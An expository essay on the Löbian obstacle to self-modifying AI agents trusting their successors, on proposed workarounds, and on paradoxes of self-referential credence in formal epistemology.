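In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff asked what Löb's theorem means for a machine designing a better version of itself. Their paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, models an agent that acts only when it has a proof that the action serves its goal. Such an agent cannot approve building a successor that reasons in the same theory and follows the same rule. They called this the Löbian obstacle. "Tiling" refers to their hope that each agent could approve another much like itself, as identical tiles cover a floor.

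### What the parent has to prove

Take a program that operates the two gates of a canal lock. Its goal G is that the gates are never both open. The program reasons in a theory T that covers arithmetic and the workings of the lock, and it carries out a timetable b only if it has proved b → G. It can also hand the controls to a new program that searches for proofs much faster but uses the same theory and the same rule. Before handing over, it has to prove that doing so leads to G. The natural argument has four steps:

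1. After the handover, the successor carries out some timetable b. (Leaving both gates shut counts as one.)
2. It carries out b only if T proves b → G. So □(b → G).
3. If □(b → G), then b → G.
4. The successor does carry out b, so G.

Steps 1 and 2 follow from the successor's code, and step 4 is ordinary logic. Step 3 is an instance of the soundness schema. The parent does not know which timetable the successor will choose, so it needs step 3 for every timetable it cannot exclude. By Löb's theorem, T proves step 3 for a given b only if it already proves b → G. Suppose b is "open both gates at noon". The parent cannot rule out b by arguing that the successor will never find a proof that b is safe, because T, if consistent, cannot prove that any statement is unprovable in T.

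The parent can still approve a successor whose behaviour it can work out, such as one that follows a fixed, safe timetable. But it lacks the general argument that the successor will have proved any action safe before taking it. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff think a self-improving agent needs this argument, because a parent that could predict every move of a cleverer successor would not need the successor. They call this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge.

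The general argument does go through if the successor uses a weaker theory, one that T proves sound. Suppose T₀ is PA plus a description of the lock, and each higher theory adds the soundness schema of the one below:

| Agent | Its theory | Theories it can trust in a successor |
|---|---|---|
| Grandparent | T₂ = T₁ + "if T₁ proves φ, then φ" | T₁ and T₀ |
| Parent | T₁ = T₀ + "if T₀ proves φ, then φ" | T₀ |
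| Child | T₀ | neither T₀ nor anything above it |

The grandparent can hand over to the parent. The grandparent reasons in T₂ that the parent will carry out b only if T₁ proves b → G, and one of T₂'s axioms then gives b → G. The parent can hand over to the child in the same way. The child can run the lock safely for years, but it cannot approve a faster program that reasons in T₀. It could approve one that uses only some of PA's induction axioms, but that program would be weaker still. A tower of n theories is enough for n − 1 handovers, so the three theories here are enough for two.

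### A chain with no last theory

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described two ways to keep the handovers going forever without the agents' theories falling below a chosen strength. One is an infinite descending chain of theories U₀, U₁, U₂, …, each of which proves the soundness schema of the next.

To build such a chain, let Uₙ be PA if n codes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, and otherwise PA plus the soundness schema of Uₙ₊₁. If some number k did code such a proof, Uₖ would be plain PA, and the theories before it would form a tower of finite height. If ZFC is consistent, no such k exists, so the chain never ends, and every theory in it is consistent. If one were inconsistent, ZFC could prove that no such k exists and so prove its own consistency, which a consistent ZFC cannot do.

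The drawback is that the theories are consistent but not sound. In an endless line of agents, one for each theory, at least one has to press a button. Each agent presses it unless its theory proves that some agent will. Agent 0 reasons about agent 1. If agent 1 doesn't press the button, then U₁ proves that some agent will, and the soundness schema of U₁, which U₀ contains, lets agent 0 infer that this is true. So U₀ proves that the button gets pressed either way, and agent 0 doesn't press it. Every later agent does the same, so nobody ever presses the button and what the theories proved is false. MIRI's researchers call this the procrastination paradox.

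All the theories in the chain therefore prove something false, and all prove that ZFC is inconsistent. This does no harm in the case of the canal lock. If both gates were ever open at once, a simulation of the lock would show it, so a consistent theory that describes the lock correctly can prove that this never happens only if it never does. These agents are reliable about goals of the form "this never happens" but unreliable about goals of the form "this happens eventually".

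### A theory with an unknown number in it

The other construction, which Benja Fallenstein proposed, lets every generation use exactly the same theory. It is known as parametric polymorphism, a term from programming for code that works unchanged whatever the value of some parameter. The theory has an extra symbol κ, which stands for an unspecified whole number, and a weakened soundness schema:

if κ > 0 and the theory proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

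Unlike the theories in the descending chain, this one is sound for every value of κ. If κ is 0, the schema is vacuously true and the other axioms are true, so every theorem is true. If κ is 1, the schema means that all theorems are true when κ is 0, which we have just shown. The same argument works for each larger κ in turn.

To use the theory, the lock program must change its rule slightly and act only on a proof that the gates will not both be open during the next κ minutes. Suppose it considers handing over to a copy of itself one minute from now. The copy will act only on a proof that the lock is safe for κ minutes after that. From this, the schema lets the original program conclude that the lock will be safe for κ − 1 minutes after the handover. Adding the minute before the handover gives the κ minutes that the original program had to prove safe. The copy can approve its own copy in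 the same way.

The drawback is that the agent never learns how large κ is. It cannot even prove that κ > 0, because the schema would then give □φ → φ for every sentence φ that does not mention κ, and by Löb's theorem the theory would be inconsistent. So an agent that relies on its successors cannot conclude that the lock will be safe for the next hundred minutes. Anyone who sees that the theory is sound for every κ can conclude this and more, but the agent cannot establish that its own theory is sound.

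### Proofs that something is assertible

Another approach is to change what the agent concludes from a proof. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, starts with a smaller case. A machine builds an assistant that reasons in the same theory and only looks for proofs. The assistant reports that it has proved A, a statement that would allow the machine to act. The machine knows that A is provable but cannot infer A from this, so it has to check the proof itself, even though it knows the check will succeed.

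Weaver shows that letting "A is provable" license whatever A licenses is not enough to fix the problem. The machine might prove "A, or A is provable" without being able to prove either half. It might also prove that every instance A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on is provable without being able to prove that A holds of all numbers. No consistent theory can make this second inference in general. Let A(n) be "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1". The theory can prove that each instance is provable, because either n codes no such proof, which a calculation confirms, or it does, and then the theory is inconsistent and proves everything. If the theory could then infer "for all n, A(n)", it would prove its own consistency.

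Weaver's remedy adds a predicate, "assertible", for sentences that one has a perfect rational justification for asserting. Its main axiom is that if φ holds, then φ is assertible. Other axioms carry assertibility through "and", "or", "for all" and modus ponens, and one more states that the axioms are assertible. The reasoner cannot infer φ from "φ is assertible". The system can show that each line of any proof is assertible, so it proves, as a single general sentence, that every theorem of the system is assertible. It also proves that its own consistency is assertible. Löb's theorem does not apply, because the system never infers φ from "φ is provable".

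The agent also needs a rule that whenever A permits an action, "A is assertible" permits it too. This rule settles the assistant's report and both of the harder cases. If the underlying arithmetic is sound, the system never proves that a false sentence of arithmetic is assertible, so the rule never leads the agent to act on one. It isn't enough for the arithmetic to be consistent. If the system is built on PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent, it proves that 0 = 1 is assertible.

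One drawback of Weaver's system is that sentences with the new predicate have to follow intuitionistic logic, which lacks the law of excluded middle ("A or not-A"). Consider a sentence L that is equivalent to "L is not assertible". The system refutes L without contradiction, but adding the assumption that every sentence is either assertible or not would let it prove that a falsehood is assertible.

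Trusting a successor is harder if it may act and not just report, because the parent then has to endorse all its future decisions at once. Each handover also adds one more "it is assertible that" in front of the goal. To stop these from piling up, Weaver adds an endless list of constants, κ₁, κ₂ and so on, each exactly one greater than the next. The first agent has to prove that the goal is assertible κ₁ times over, the second κ₂ times over, and the layer added at each handover makes up the difference of one. No list of ordinary whole numbers can go down by one forever, but the axioms are consistent because any finite part of the list can be satisfied. Weaver thinks a solution without such nonstandard numbers is unlikely unless the problem changes fundamentally. A simpler option is to let the successor think but not act, making it an assistant again.

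Newer work has not found a repair without drawbacks. In the lecture notes *Gödel, Löb, and self-referential AI*, Grigoryan (2026) reviews limits on proof length, probabilistic reasoning, and agents that treat each other as black boxes, and judges that none fully resolves the obstacle.

### Does the obstacle matter?

People plan around their own future decisions all the time without being hindered by Löb's theorem. Programs that analyse other programs also do useful work, although no program can settle every question about every program. Critics of this research have therefore asked why the theorem should be an obstacle for a future machine.

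Program analysis works because the analyst can inspect a program's details, such as a counter that goes down on every pass and so guarantees that a loop ends. The parent can't inspect a successor it has not designed yet, or that successor's own successor. It can argue only from how these successors come about, for example that each one approves only what it has proved safe.

People do not rewrite themselves millions of times, as a self-modifying AI might. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the post that announced the paper, Yudkowsky argues that a long series of modifications is very dangerous if each one carries its own small risk of disaster. A one-in-a-million risk per change, repeated independently over a million changes, gives a 63% chance of at least one disaster. Proofs from true axioms carry no such separate risk at each step. Yudkowsky grants that the model is far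 from how a realistic AI would work. He compares it to a recipe for perfect chess that needs infinite computing power, which nobody could run but which anyone who understands the game should be able to write down.

In 2016 the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, had twelve anonymous reviewers assess some of MIRI's papers. One thought that reflection was probably not a problem for reasoners who judge their own reliability on the kind of evidence people use. Replying for MIRI in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) agreed with most of this, since people do more or less trust themselves. But he did not accept that rules of thumb escape the problem just because they are not proofs. He argued that a rule of thumb that approximates a failing method will probably not work well either.

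Another reviewer suggested building a very tall tower of theories. I think this is the best practical answer to the obstacle. The program that lists the axioms of Tₙ can take n as an input, so a tower of a billion theories needs hardly more text than a tower of three. The agent would have to use its levels carefully, since relying on its own future proofs also uses them up. Soares accepted that this helps "in a sense" but was not looking for a workaround. He saw the obstacle as a symptom of how little anyone understands reasoning about reasoning, and thought a tall tower would hide that symptom.

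An agent might also follow its rule without believing in its reasoning at all, just as a calculator does sums without first proving that they are useful. This works until the agent has to choose between following the rule and doing something else. Suppose someone offers the lock program's owner ten dollars to switch it off for good. To have a good reason to turn the offer down, the program would have to expect its own future decisions to be worth more than ten dollars. Paul Christiano, in *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, asks why an agent without such trust should think its continued existence valuable. A designer could build in a fixed preference for staying switched on or for gathering information, but the agent would then have no reason for the preference and no way to notice when it had become a bad one.

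The post *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues that an agent should not expect to prove that a theory can be trusted. Whether the theory is sound depends on what its symbols refer to, and manipulating the symbols cannot settle that. For example, a chess program that knows nothing about castling will draw false conclusions about real games, however carefully it reasons. The post compares this to David Hume's problem of induction, in which nobody can justify their way of reasoning without assuming something, and everybody has to assume that it works. An agent that makes this assumption about its own proofs can extend it to anyone else's proofs in the same theory. It can also test the assumption against experience and revise it.

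In the comments on the post, a critic replied that writing the assumption down only gives the agent a stronger theory, with which it can trust agents that use the old theory but still not itself. The critic added that if the assumption stays unwritten, it was unclear what the agent would do differently. The post's author answered that the agent's reasoning doesn't change, and that the mistake was to demand a proof.

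I think the post's argument holds for assistants but not for successors. A designer can tell a machine to act on any proof in its theory, whoever found it, which is close to Weaver's rule. But a machine choosing between designs for its successor has to predict how each would turn out. To do that, it has to reason from the assumption that such proofs can be trusted, and Löb's theorem applies to that reasoning.

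### Programs that defy the verdict

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, approach self-improvement through computation instead of proof. In their model, an agent is a program, and every program has a score that measures how good it really is but may not be computable. A gate is a program that takes the current agent p and a candidate q and always answers yes or no. A yes approves the update, and it is correct if q's score is higher than p's. The ideal gate would approve every candidate that is an improvement and reject all others.

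No gate can correctly decide, for every pair of programs, whether the second scores higher than the first, even when the score is very simple. Suppose a program scores 1 if it outputs 1 on input 0, and scores 0 otherwise. Let p be a program that outputs 0, so its score is 0. By Kleene's recursion theorem, a program can use its own code, so there is a program q that runs the gate on the pair (p, q), then outputs 0 if the gate approves q and 1 if the gate rejects it. The gate is therefore wrong about q, because it either approves q when q scores no higher than p or rejects q when q scores higher.

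This argument and Löb's both rely on self-reference, but in different places. Here it is in the candidate, which someone built to defy this particular gate. The argument does not refer to axioms or consistency, and it applies however the gate reaches its verdicts. The 2026 theorem is compatible with a gate that fails only on contrived candidates like q, and few people would mind such failures. In the Löbian obstacle, the successor is honest and may be an excellent program, and the parent is free to reject any successor. Löb's theorem shows that the parent has to reject its own equals, at least if it judges them by the general argument.

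Both results apply to gates that require a proof before approving a change. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a 2003 design, rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is worthwhile. Moser and colleagues show that such a gate, if its proof system is sound, never approves a bad update but misses infinitely many good ones. The agent in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's model is also such a gate, and Löb's theorem identifies some of the good updates it misses.

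The limit still holds if we ask for less. Suppose a program only has to pick one improvement from a list of proposals whenever the list contains one, and may read the code that generates the list. The generator can put a candidate at the top that fails if the program picks it and succeeds otherwise, and fill the rest of the list with copies of p. The limit also holds if the gate may toss coins and be wrong up to a third of the time, because a deterministic program could work through all the possible tosses and return the more likely verdict.

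Time limits do help. If the score counts only what a program does within a fixed number of steps, and the list of proposals is finite, a gate can score every candidate by running it. The program q is then harmless, because it would have to run the gate first, which takes longer than the limit, so it scores nothing. But the gate needs more time than any candidate it checks, so, as in the tower of theories, the checker has to be stronger than what it checks.

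Even then, a program can get worse through a long series of updates that the gate correctly approves. Suppose a program solves ten tasks, but all of them too slowly for the time limit. Its measured score is 0, although its true score is 10. An update makes one task fast enough to count and breaks another, so the measured score rises to 1, the true score falls to 9, and the gate approves the update. After five such updates, both scores are 5. This can happen without anyone trying to fool the gate. A check with a longer time limit would expose the loss, and Moser and colleagues recommend running one from time to time.

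## Why exact probabilities run into the same paradoxes

An agent that acts only on proofs cannot use a general argument to approve its equals, but an agent could also act on probabilities. *Trusting Yourself (Formally)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an AI that consults a deduction engine before it acts. The AI could save energy by replacing the engine with a source of pseudo-random verdicts, so it needs a reason to think the engine is worth keeping. An agent that is sure of its own correctness ends up believing everything. The post discusses an agent that is only 99% sure.

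One commenter saw no difficulty, because the engine could deduce that random verdicts lead to bad decisions. The post's author replied with an example in which the AI chooses between two boxes, and the engine reports that box A contains a nickel and that opening box B is fatal. To value such reports in advance, the AI has to accept "if the engine says that A is the better box, then A is the better box". By Löb's theorem, the engine proves this only if it already proves that A is better. The author thought that adding some "probably"s might help, and that never giving anything credence 1 might be enough to avoid the problem.

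### Believing oneself well calibrated

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events to which she gives 70% happen 70% of the time. The post turns this into a condition on a reasoner's beliefs about its own credence in a sentence A at some time T. Leaving out the corner marks around A, the condition is that, for every p,

P(cr(A) = p and A) = p × P(cr(A) = p).

Suppose the reasoner thinks there is a 20% chance that its credence in A at time T will be 0.7. It must then think there is a 14% chance that its credence will be 0.7 and A is true.

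When p is 1, the condition requires the reasoner to rule out being certain of A while A is false. The reasoner is therefore certain that "if cr(A) = 1, then A", which is the soundness schema with certainty in place of proof. According to the post, Löb's argument would then make the reasoner certain of A, whatever A is, though this conclusion is qualified with "I think". The caution is reasonable because Löb's proof also uses condition 3, so the reasoner would have to be certain of its own certainties, which the laws of probability do not require.

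Under the post's weaker condition, the credence on the left may be anything from (p − 0.01) · P(cr(A) = p) to (p + 0.01) · P(cr(A) = p), so a reasoner that expects to be certain of A can still allow a 1% chance that A is false. This condition still leads to contradictory beliefs, a question the post leaves open. The sentence that shows this also limits what a reasoner can know about its own credences.

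### Exact self-knowledge

A reasoner has exact self-knowledge if it is certain of a statement about its own credences exactly when that statement is true. The diagonal lemma gives a credence liar λ with

λ ↔ cr(λ) < 1,

roughly "I am not certain of this sentence". The theory proves this equivalence, so a coherent reasoner gives λ and "cr(λ) < 1" the same credence. There are two cases:

- Suppose its credence in λ is 1. Then it is also certain that cr(λ) < 1. But this statement about its credences is false, and exact self-knowledge rules out being certain of it.
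- Suppose its credence in λ is below 1. Then "cr(λ) < 1" is true, so by exact self-knowledge the reasoner is certain of it. Its credence in λ is therefore 1 after all.

So no coherent credence function has exact self-knowledge. The argument does not rely on proofs or computation, so infinite time to think would not help the reasoner. It also does not assume self-trust, and holds even if the reasoner expects to be wrong about everything except its own credences.

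The argument depends little on coherence, because the only law of probability it uses is that equivalent sentences get equal credence. Even this law is unnecessary if we write λ in English as "I am not certain of this sentence". Then λ and the statement about λ's credence are the same sentence, so even a reasoner with wildly incoherent credences faces the same two cases.

### Which principles a reasoner can accept

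A reasoner might also adopt principles about its credences as axioms and prove things from them. Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2022), in *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability*, look for a basic set of such axioms. "Typefree" means that the sentences that receive credences may themselves mention credences. Two principles suggest themselves:

- From a proof of φ, infer cr(φ) = 1.
- If cr(φ) = 1, then φ.

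The principle that whatever has credence 1 is true and the inference from proof to certainty together lead to the paradox of the knower, so one of them has to go. Logicians who faced the same choice for truth have built some theories that drop the first and others that drop the second. For credences, Cieśliński and colleagues drop the principle that whatever has credence 1 is true. Most philosophers reject the view that only necessary truths deserve credence 1, which would imply this principle. It seems natural to give credence 1 to a simple observation, though the observation could have turned out otherwise. Cieśliński and colleagues keep the inference from proof to certainty because the standard axioms of probability give credence 1 to necessary truths, and whatever follows from mathematics and the laws of rational credence is presumably necessary.

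The resulting system contains the usual laws of probability for finitely many sentences. For each sentence of pure mathematics, it also contains an axiom that gives the sentence credence 1 exactly when the sentence is true. This is an extreme idealisation, because such a reasoner is never in doubt about arithmetic. Its remaining problems come from sentences about credences.

One might expect this reasoner to accept that it is certain of its own certainties: if cr(φ) = 1, then cr(cr(φ) = 1) = 1. Adding this principle as an axiom produces a contradiction, again through λ:

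1. The system proves "if cr(λ) = 1, then not-λ", so the reasoner is certain of this conditional.
2. Suppose cr(λ) = 1. By the new axiom, the reasoner is certain that cr(λ) = 1, so by the conditional it is certain of not-λ. But then cr(λ) = 0, which contradicts the supposition.
3. So cr(λ) < 1. This is equivalent to λ, so the system has now proved λ.
4. From this proof it infers cr(λ) = 1, which contradicts step 3.

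The last step requires the reasoner to have used the principle in a proof, so the argument leaves open whether some credence function satisfies the principle in every case without the reasoner holding it as an axiom.

The reasoner also cannot accept the principle "if I am not certain of φ, then I am certain that I am not" or its converse, "if I am certain that I am not certain of φ, then I am not". *Axioms for Type-Free Subjective Probability* (Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb, 2024), the journal version of the paper, gives the proof for the converse. Suppose λ is false, so that the reasoner is certain of λ. It is then certain of the equivalent statement that it is not certain of λ, so by the converse principle it is not certain of λ. This contradicts the supposition, so λ is true. But this argument proves λ, so the reasoner is certain of λ, which makes λ false.

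The reasoner can still consistently accept one introspection principle, that if it is certain that it is certain of φ, then it is certain of φ. Provability in PA follows the opposite pattern, since PA proves every instance of □φ → □□φ but not every instance of the converse, □□φ → □φ.

The system assigns credence 1 to each of its theorems, but it cannot prove that it always does so. Suppose a consistent extension S of the system proves "if S proves φ, then cr(φ) = 1" for every φ. Cieśliński and colleagues refute this with a self-referential sentence, but 0 = 1 is enough. S proves that 0 = 1 does not have credence 1, so S would also prove that it does not prove 0 = 1. S would then prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out.

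The paper leaves open a conditional version, in which the reasoner's credence in φ, given that S proves φ, is 1 whenever it gives nonzero credence to S proving φ. The same example seems to rule this version out too. The reasoner's credence in 0 = 1 is 0 conditional on anything, so S would have to prove that the reasoner gives credence 0 to "S proves 0 = 1". Since "S proves 0 = 1" is a sentence of pure arithmetic, and the axioms imply that any such sentence the reasoner is certain of is true, S would again prove its own consistency.

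### Adding up infinitely many possibilities

Coherence allowed a reasoner to give credence 0.1 to "some number codes a proof of G" and credence 0 to each particular number. Countable additivity rules this out, because it requires the credence that some number has a property to be the limit, as n grows, of the credences that one of 0, 1, …, n has it. Here each of those credences is 0, so the credence that some number codes a proof of G must also be 0.

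Adding this requirement to the typefree axioms gives a system that is consistent but ω-inconsistent. The argument adapts one that Vann McGee published for truth in 1985. Let δ be a sentence equivalent to "at least one sentence on the following list is false":

- I am certain of δ.
- I am certain that I am certain of δ.
- I am certain that I am certain that I am certain of δ, and so on.

Suppose δ is false. Then every sentence on the list is true. Each sentence after the first states that the reasoner is certain of the one before it, so the reasoner is certain of each sentence on the list. By countable additivity, it is also certain that they are all true, and therefore that δ is false. But the first sentence states that the reasoner is certain of δ. It cannot be certain of both δ and its negation, so we have proved δ.

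The system infers from this proof that the reasoner is certain of δ, then that the reasoner is certain of being certain, and so on down the list. The system therefore proves each sentence on the list separately, but it also proves that one of them is false.

Cieśliński and colleagues consider this almost as bad as a contradiction, and do not recommend the stronger system as a theory of credence. Its theorems of pure mathematics are all true, but no reading of cr makes all its theorems about credences true of the ordinary numbers. The version with only finite additivity has such a reading and proves no mathematics that its background theory can't already prove.

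### An agent that is 99% sure

The calibration condition closely resembles a principle that the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984. Under this principle, if a rational person supposes that her later credence in A will be p, her present credence in A on that supposition should also be p. This is the calibration condition written as a conditional probability, except when she assigns zero probability to having that later credence. The principle has well-known counterexamples. Someone who expects to take a drug that will convince her she can fly should not defer to what she will believe after taking it. Van Fraassen thought that the version that replaces her later credence with her present one was uncontroversial.

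Cieśliński and colleagues show that the present-tense version contradicts their axioms. In terms of calibration, the argument is that λ and "cr(λ) = 1" cannot both be true, so the reasoner gives their conjunction credence 0. Calibration with p = 1 requires that credence to equal P(cr(λ) = 1), so the reasoner also gives credence 0 to being certain of λ. Since λ is equivalent to the reasoner not being certain of λ, its credence in λ is 1. If calibration is one of its axioms, the reasoner can follow this argument and prove that cr(λ) = 1. It is then certain that cr(λ) = 1, which contradicts the credence of 0 it gave that sentence.

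This answers the question in *Trusting Yourself (Formally)*, because the 1% margin makes no difference. The weaker condition requires the credence in the conjunction to be at least 0.99 × P(cr(λ) = 1). That credence is 0, so P(cr(λ) = 1) must still be 0, and the rest of the argument is unchanged. A reasoner that thought its certainties had only a 1% chance of being right would reach the same contradiction.

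Using a principle about the reasoner's later credences does little to avoid the paradoxes. If the reasoner gets no new evidence in the meantime and has no other reason to change its mind, its credences will stay the same, so the principle is in effect about its present credences.

### Deferring to the rational credence

These arguments all concern what a reasoner thinks of its own credences, which it may well regard as unreliable. It might do better to defer to the credences that a perfectly rational reasoner would have in its place. Christensen (2010), in *Rational Reflection*, starts from the idea that nobody can rationally believe something while rationally believing it is irrational to believe it. The corresponding principle for credences is rational reflection: given that the rational credence in A is r, one's credence in A should be r.

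Many philosophers reject rational reflection, partly because of an ambiguity that Adam Elga pointed out in 2013. Suppose you learn that the rational credence in A was 0.6 before you learned this. That fact may itself be evidence about A, in which case 0.6 is no longer the right credence.

Schechter, in *A Liar-Like Paradox for Rational Reflection Principles*, derives a contradiction from a principle so weak that Elga's problem does not affect it. It covers only the case where r is 0, and new evidence can never raise a credence from 0 if the reasoner gave that evidence some chance beforehand. From here to the end of the argument, let cr stand for the ideally rational credence. In its simplest form, the principle is

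cr(A and cr(A) = 0) = 0.

That is, a rational reasoner gives no credence to "A is true, and the rational credence in A is 0". This principle resembles G. E. Moore's observation that there is something wrong with believing "it is raining, and I don't believe that it is raining". Elga's replacement for rational reflection implies the principle, at least if there are countably many candidates for the rational credence function.

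Now let Z be a sentence provably equivalent to "cr(Z) = 0", roughly "it is irrational to give this sentence any credence":

1. By the principle, cr(Z and cr(Z) = 0) = 0.
2. Since "cr(Z) = 0" is equivalent to Z, it follows that cr(Z and Z) = 0.
3. "Z and Z" is equivalent to Z, so cr(Z) = 0.
4. This is equivalent to Z, so we have proved Z.
5. The rational credence in something proved is not 0, so cr(Z) is not 0, which contradicts step 3.

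Some philosophers respond to the ordinary liar paradox by changing logic, for example by giving up proof by contradiction or the rule that every sentence is true or false. Schechter's argument uses neither, so these changes do not block it. The only logical facts it needs are simple ones about "and", such as that "Z and Z" is equivalent to Z.

Accepting the contradiction doesn't help either, because a variant of the argument proves that every claim deserves credence 1. Take "Santa Claus exists" again, and let C be equivalent to "C has the same rational credence as 'C and Santa Claus exists'". These two credences are equal exactly when "C and Santa Claus does not exist" has credence 0, so C is true exactly when that sentence has credence 0. The weak principle gives credence 0 to the sentence being true while having credence 0. Since the sentence includes C, its truth already implies that it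 has credence 0, so the principle gives the sentence itself credence 0. This proves C, so C has credence 1, and therefore so does "Santa Claus exists".

Schechter lists ways to avoid the paradox and finds drawbacks in all of them. Rejecting even the weak principle may be the best option, but it more or less means giving up the connection between what it is rational to believe and what it is rational to believe about rationality. One could say that Z has no rational credence, though Z seems perfectly meaningful. One could split "rational credence" into a hierarchy, where each level applies only to sentences about lower levels, but then no single credence function behaves normally on the whole language. The last resort is to deny that "A and A" is equivalent to A.

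### Alice's promotion

Ordinary situations can have the same structure as sentences about one's own credences. *Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore 2016) gives the example of Alice, who is up for promotion and whose insecure boss dislikes confident people. He will promote her if and only if her credence that she will be promoted is below 1/2. Alice knows this and cannot hide her confidence. If her credence is 0.3, she is certain to be promoted, and if it is 0.8, she is certain not to be.

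Campbell-Moore adapted the case from one by Hilary Greaves, in which the chance of promotion is 1 minus Alice's credence. In Greaves's version, a credence of 1/2 is stable because it matches the chance it brings about. The sharp threshold in Campbell-Moore's version removes this stable point.

Let M be a sentence equivalent to "Alice's credence in M is not at least 1/2". A language can exclude M by giving Alice a hierarchy of credence symbols or by using a symbol that attaches to sentences without naming them. Campbell-Moore (2015) objects in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* that such languages cannot express ordinary claims about all of someone's beliefs, such as "Annie is certain that Billy is unsure about something". A sentence can also refer to itself by accident. Suppose Smith, a candidate for prime minister, declares that he does not have high credence in anything the next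 prime minister says today. If Smith wins, he has made a claim about his own credence in that claim.

Michael Caie used a sentence like M in 2013 to argue that a rational person's credences can be incoherent. Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, sets out his argument. It assumes only that Alice is more confident than not about which side of 1/2 her credence in M lies on:

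1. Suppose her credence in M is not at least 1/2. By introspection, she gives more than 1/2 to the statement that it is not. But that statement is M, so her credence in M is above 1/2, a contradiction.
2. So her credence in M is at least 1/2. By introspection, she gives more than 1/2 to the statement that it is, which is not-M.
3. Her credences in M and not-M therefore add up to more than 1.

The LessWrong author's suggestion that the agent refuse to give any sentence credence 1 would not have prevented the problem, because Alice is not certain of anything in this argument.

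There are at least four ways to respond, and they give Alice different attitudes to M:

| Response | Attitude to M | Attitude to not-M | What gives way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoherent credences | 1/2 | 1 | The laws of probability |
| Kripke-style semantics | A range from 0 to 1 | A range from 0 to 1 | Certainty that "M or not-M" |
| Suspended judgement | A set of credences on both sides of 1/2 | The same | A single credence for every sentence |
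| Limited introspection | 1/2 | 1/2 | Alice's knowledge of her own credence |

#### Incoherent credences

Caie keeps introspection. Giving it up for coherence would mean that rationality sometimes requires people to have poor access to their own minds, which he finds implausible. He also argues that incoherent credences are more accurate in this case. If Alice is coherent and gives M credence x, then M is true when x is below 1/2 and false otherwise. Her best choice is x = 1/2, which leaves her off by 1/2 on both M and not-M, for a total squared error of 1/2. If she instead gives 1/2 to M and 1 to not-M, M is still false, but she is exactly right about not-M, so the total squared error falls to 1/4.

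Caie judges each possible set of credences by how accurate it would be if Alice adopted it. This method also rewards people for denying the obvious, as another of Greaves's examples shows. Emily sees a child playing in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind. If she is certain that there is a child in front of her, each of the ten comes out to play with a chance of 1/2. If she is certain that there is none, all ten come out. If she trusts her eyes, she has a squared error of 1/4 for each of the ten, or 2.5 in total. If she denies what she sees, she has an error of 1 for the child in front of her but can be exactly right about the other ten.

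Campbell-Moore shows that Caie's way of scoring can also require negative credences and different credences in logically equivalent sentences. She would prefer Alice to judge a possible set of credences by its expected accuracy, calculated from her current credences. Betting does not settle the matter, since a bookmaker who knows Alice's credence can take her money whatever it is. If it is below 1/2, Alice will sell a bet on M that is bound to win, and otherwise she will buy one that is bound to lose. Campbell-Moore concludes that people should not bet at the odds their credences suggest in this case.

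In her 2015 reply to Caie (abstract on PhilPeople), Campbell-Moore argues that coherence does not cause the failure of introspection. The sentence λ, "I am not certain of this sentence", supports her argument. Alice can know her exact credence in M if she is incoherent, but λ rules out exact self-knowledge for coherent and incoherent reasoners alike. Caie's response therefore gives up the laws of probability without achieving full introspection.

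#### A range instead of a number

Campbell-Moore's own proposal extends Saul Kripke's 1975 theory of truth. Kripke evaluated sentences in stages, beginning with those that do not mention truth, and left the liar sentence without a truth value because no stage assigns it one. Applying this method to credences also requires specifying the alternatives that the reasoner considers possible.

Suppose an urn holds 30 yellow, 30 blue and 30 red balls. Someone draws a ball and tells Alice only whether it is yellow. If it is blue, she knows it is not yellow and gives blue and red a credence of 1/2 each. The evaluation then runs like this:

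1. "The ball is blue" is true in the case where the ball is blue and false in the other two.
2. "Alice's credence in blue is at least 1/2" is true in the blue and red cases, and false in the yellow case.
3. "Alice is certain that her credence in blue is at least 1/2" is true in the blue and red cases, because these are the only ones she considers possible there.

Suppose a sentence is true in cases with a total weight of 1/3, false in cases with a total weight of 1/3, and undecided in the rest. Its probability will end up between 1/3 and 2/3, so we can already call "the probability is at least 0.3" true and "the probability is at least 0.7" false, but we have to leave "the probability is at least 0.5" open. Later stages fill in gaps without changing earlier verdicts, until eventually nothing changes.

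This process never assigns M a truth value, because evaluating M requires first knowing Alice's credence in it, which depends on where M is true. M therefore gets the whole range from 0 to 1. So does "M or not-M", although it looks like a truth of logic, because under Kripke's scheme an "or" statement becomes true only once one of its halves is true. But "0 = 0 or M" gets probability 1. The ranges can also satisfy a suitable form of countable additivity, which could not be safely added to the typefree axioms.

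After the last stage, Campbell-Moore treats every undecided claim of the form "the probability is at least r" as not holding. So Alice's credence in M is not at least 1/2, and M holds. If she could recognise this by introspection, the contradiction would return. Campbell-Moore therefore restates introspection with a truth predicate: if it is *true* that Alice's credence in M is not at least 1/2, then she is certain of it. The truth predicate covers only what the stages settled, and they did not settle M. Introspection is now consistent, but we have to accept that M holds while "M is true" does not.

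Campbell-Moore's thesis also develops a version that keeps classical logic and ordinary probabilities by repeatedly revising the probabilities. This produces an endless sequence of interpretations, and it is hard to say that any one of them is correct.

#### Suspended judgement

Bowen thinks that Alice should suspend judgement on M rather than give it a credence of 1/2. A credence of 1/2 would be a definite opinion, like the opinion about heads of someone who knows that a coin is fair. Bowen represents suspended judgement by a set of coherent credence functions whose values for M range from well below 1/2 to well above it. Alice then does not consider M more likely than not-M, less likely, or equally likely. Caie's argument does not apply to her because it depends on her having a single credence in M.

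This gives up much less than Caie does, since every function in the set still obeys the laws of probability. But the boss still has to decide. If suspending judgement counts as not having a credence of at least 1/2, Alice will get the promotion. She can work this out, and then she has no reason to suspend judgement.

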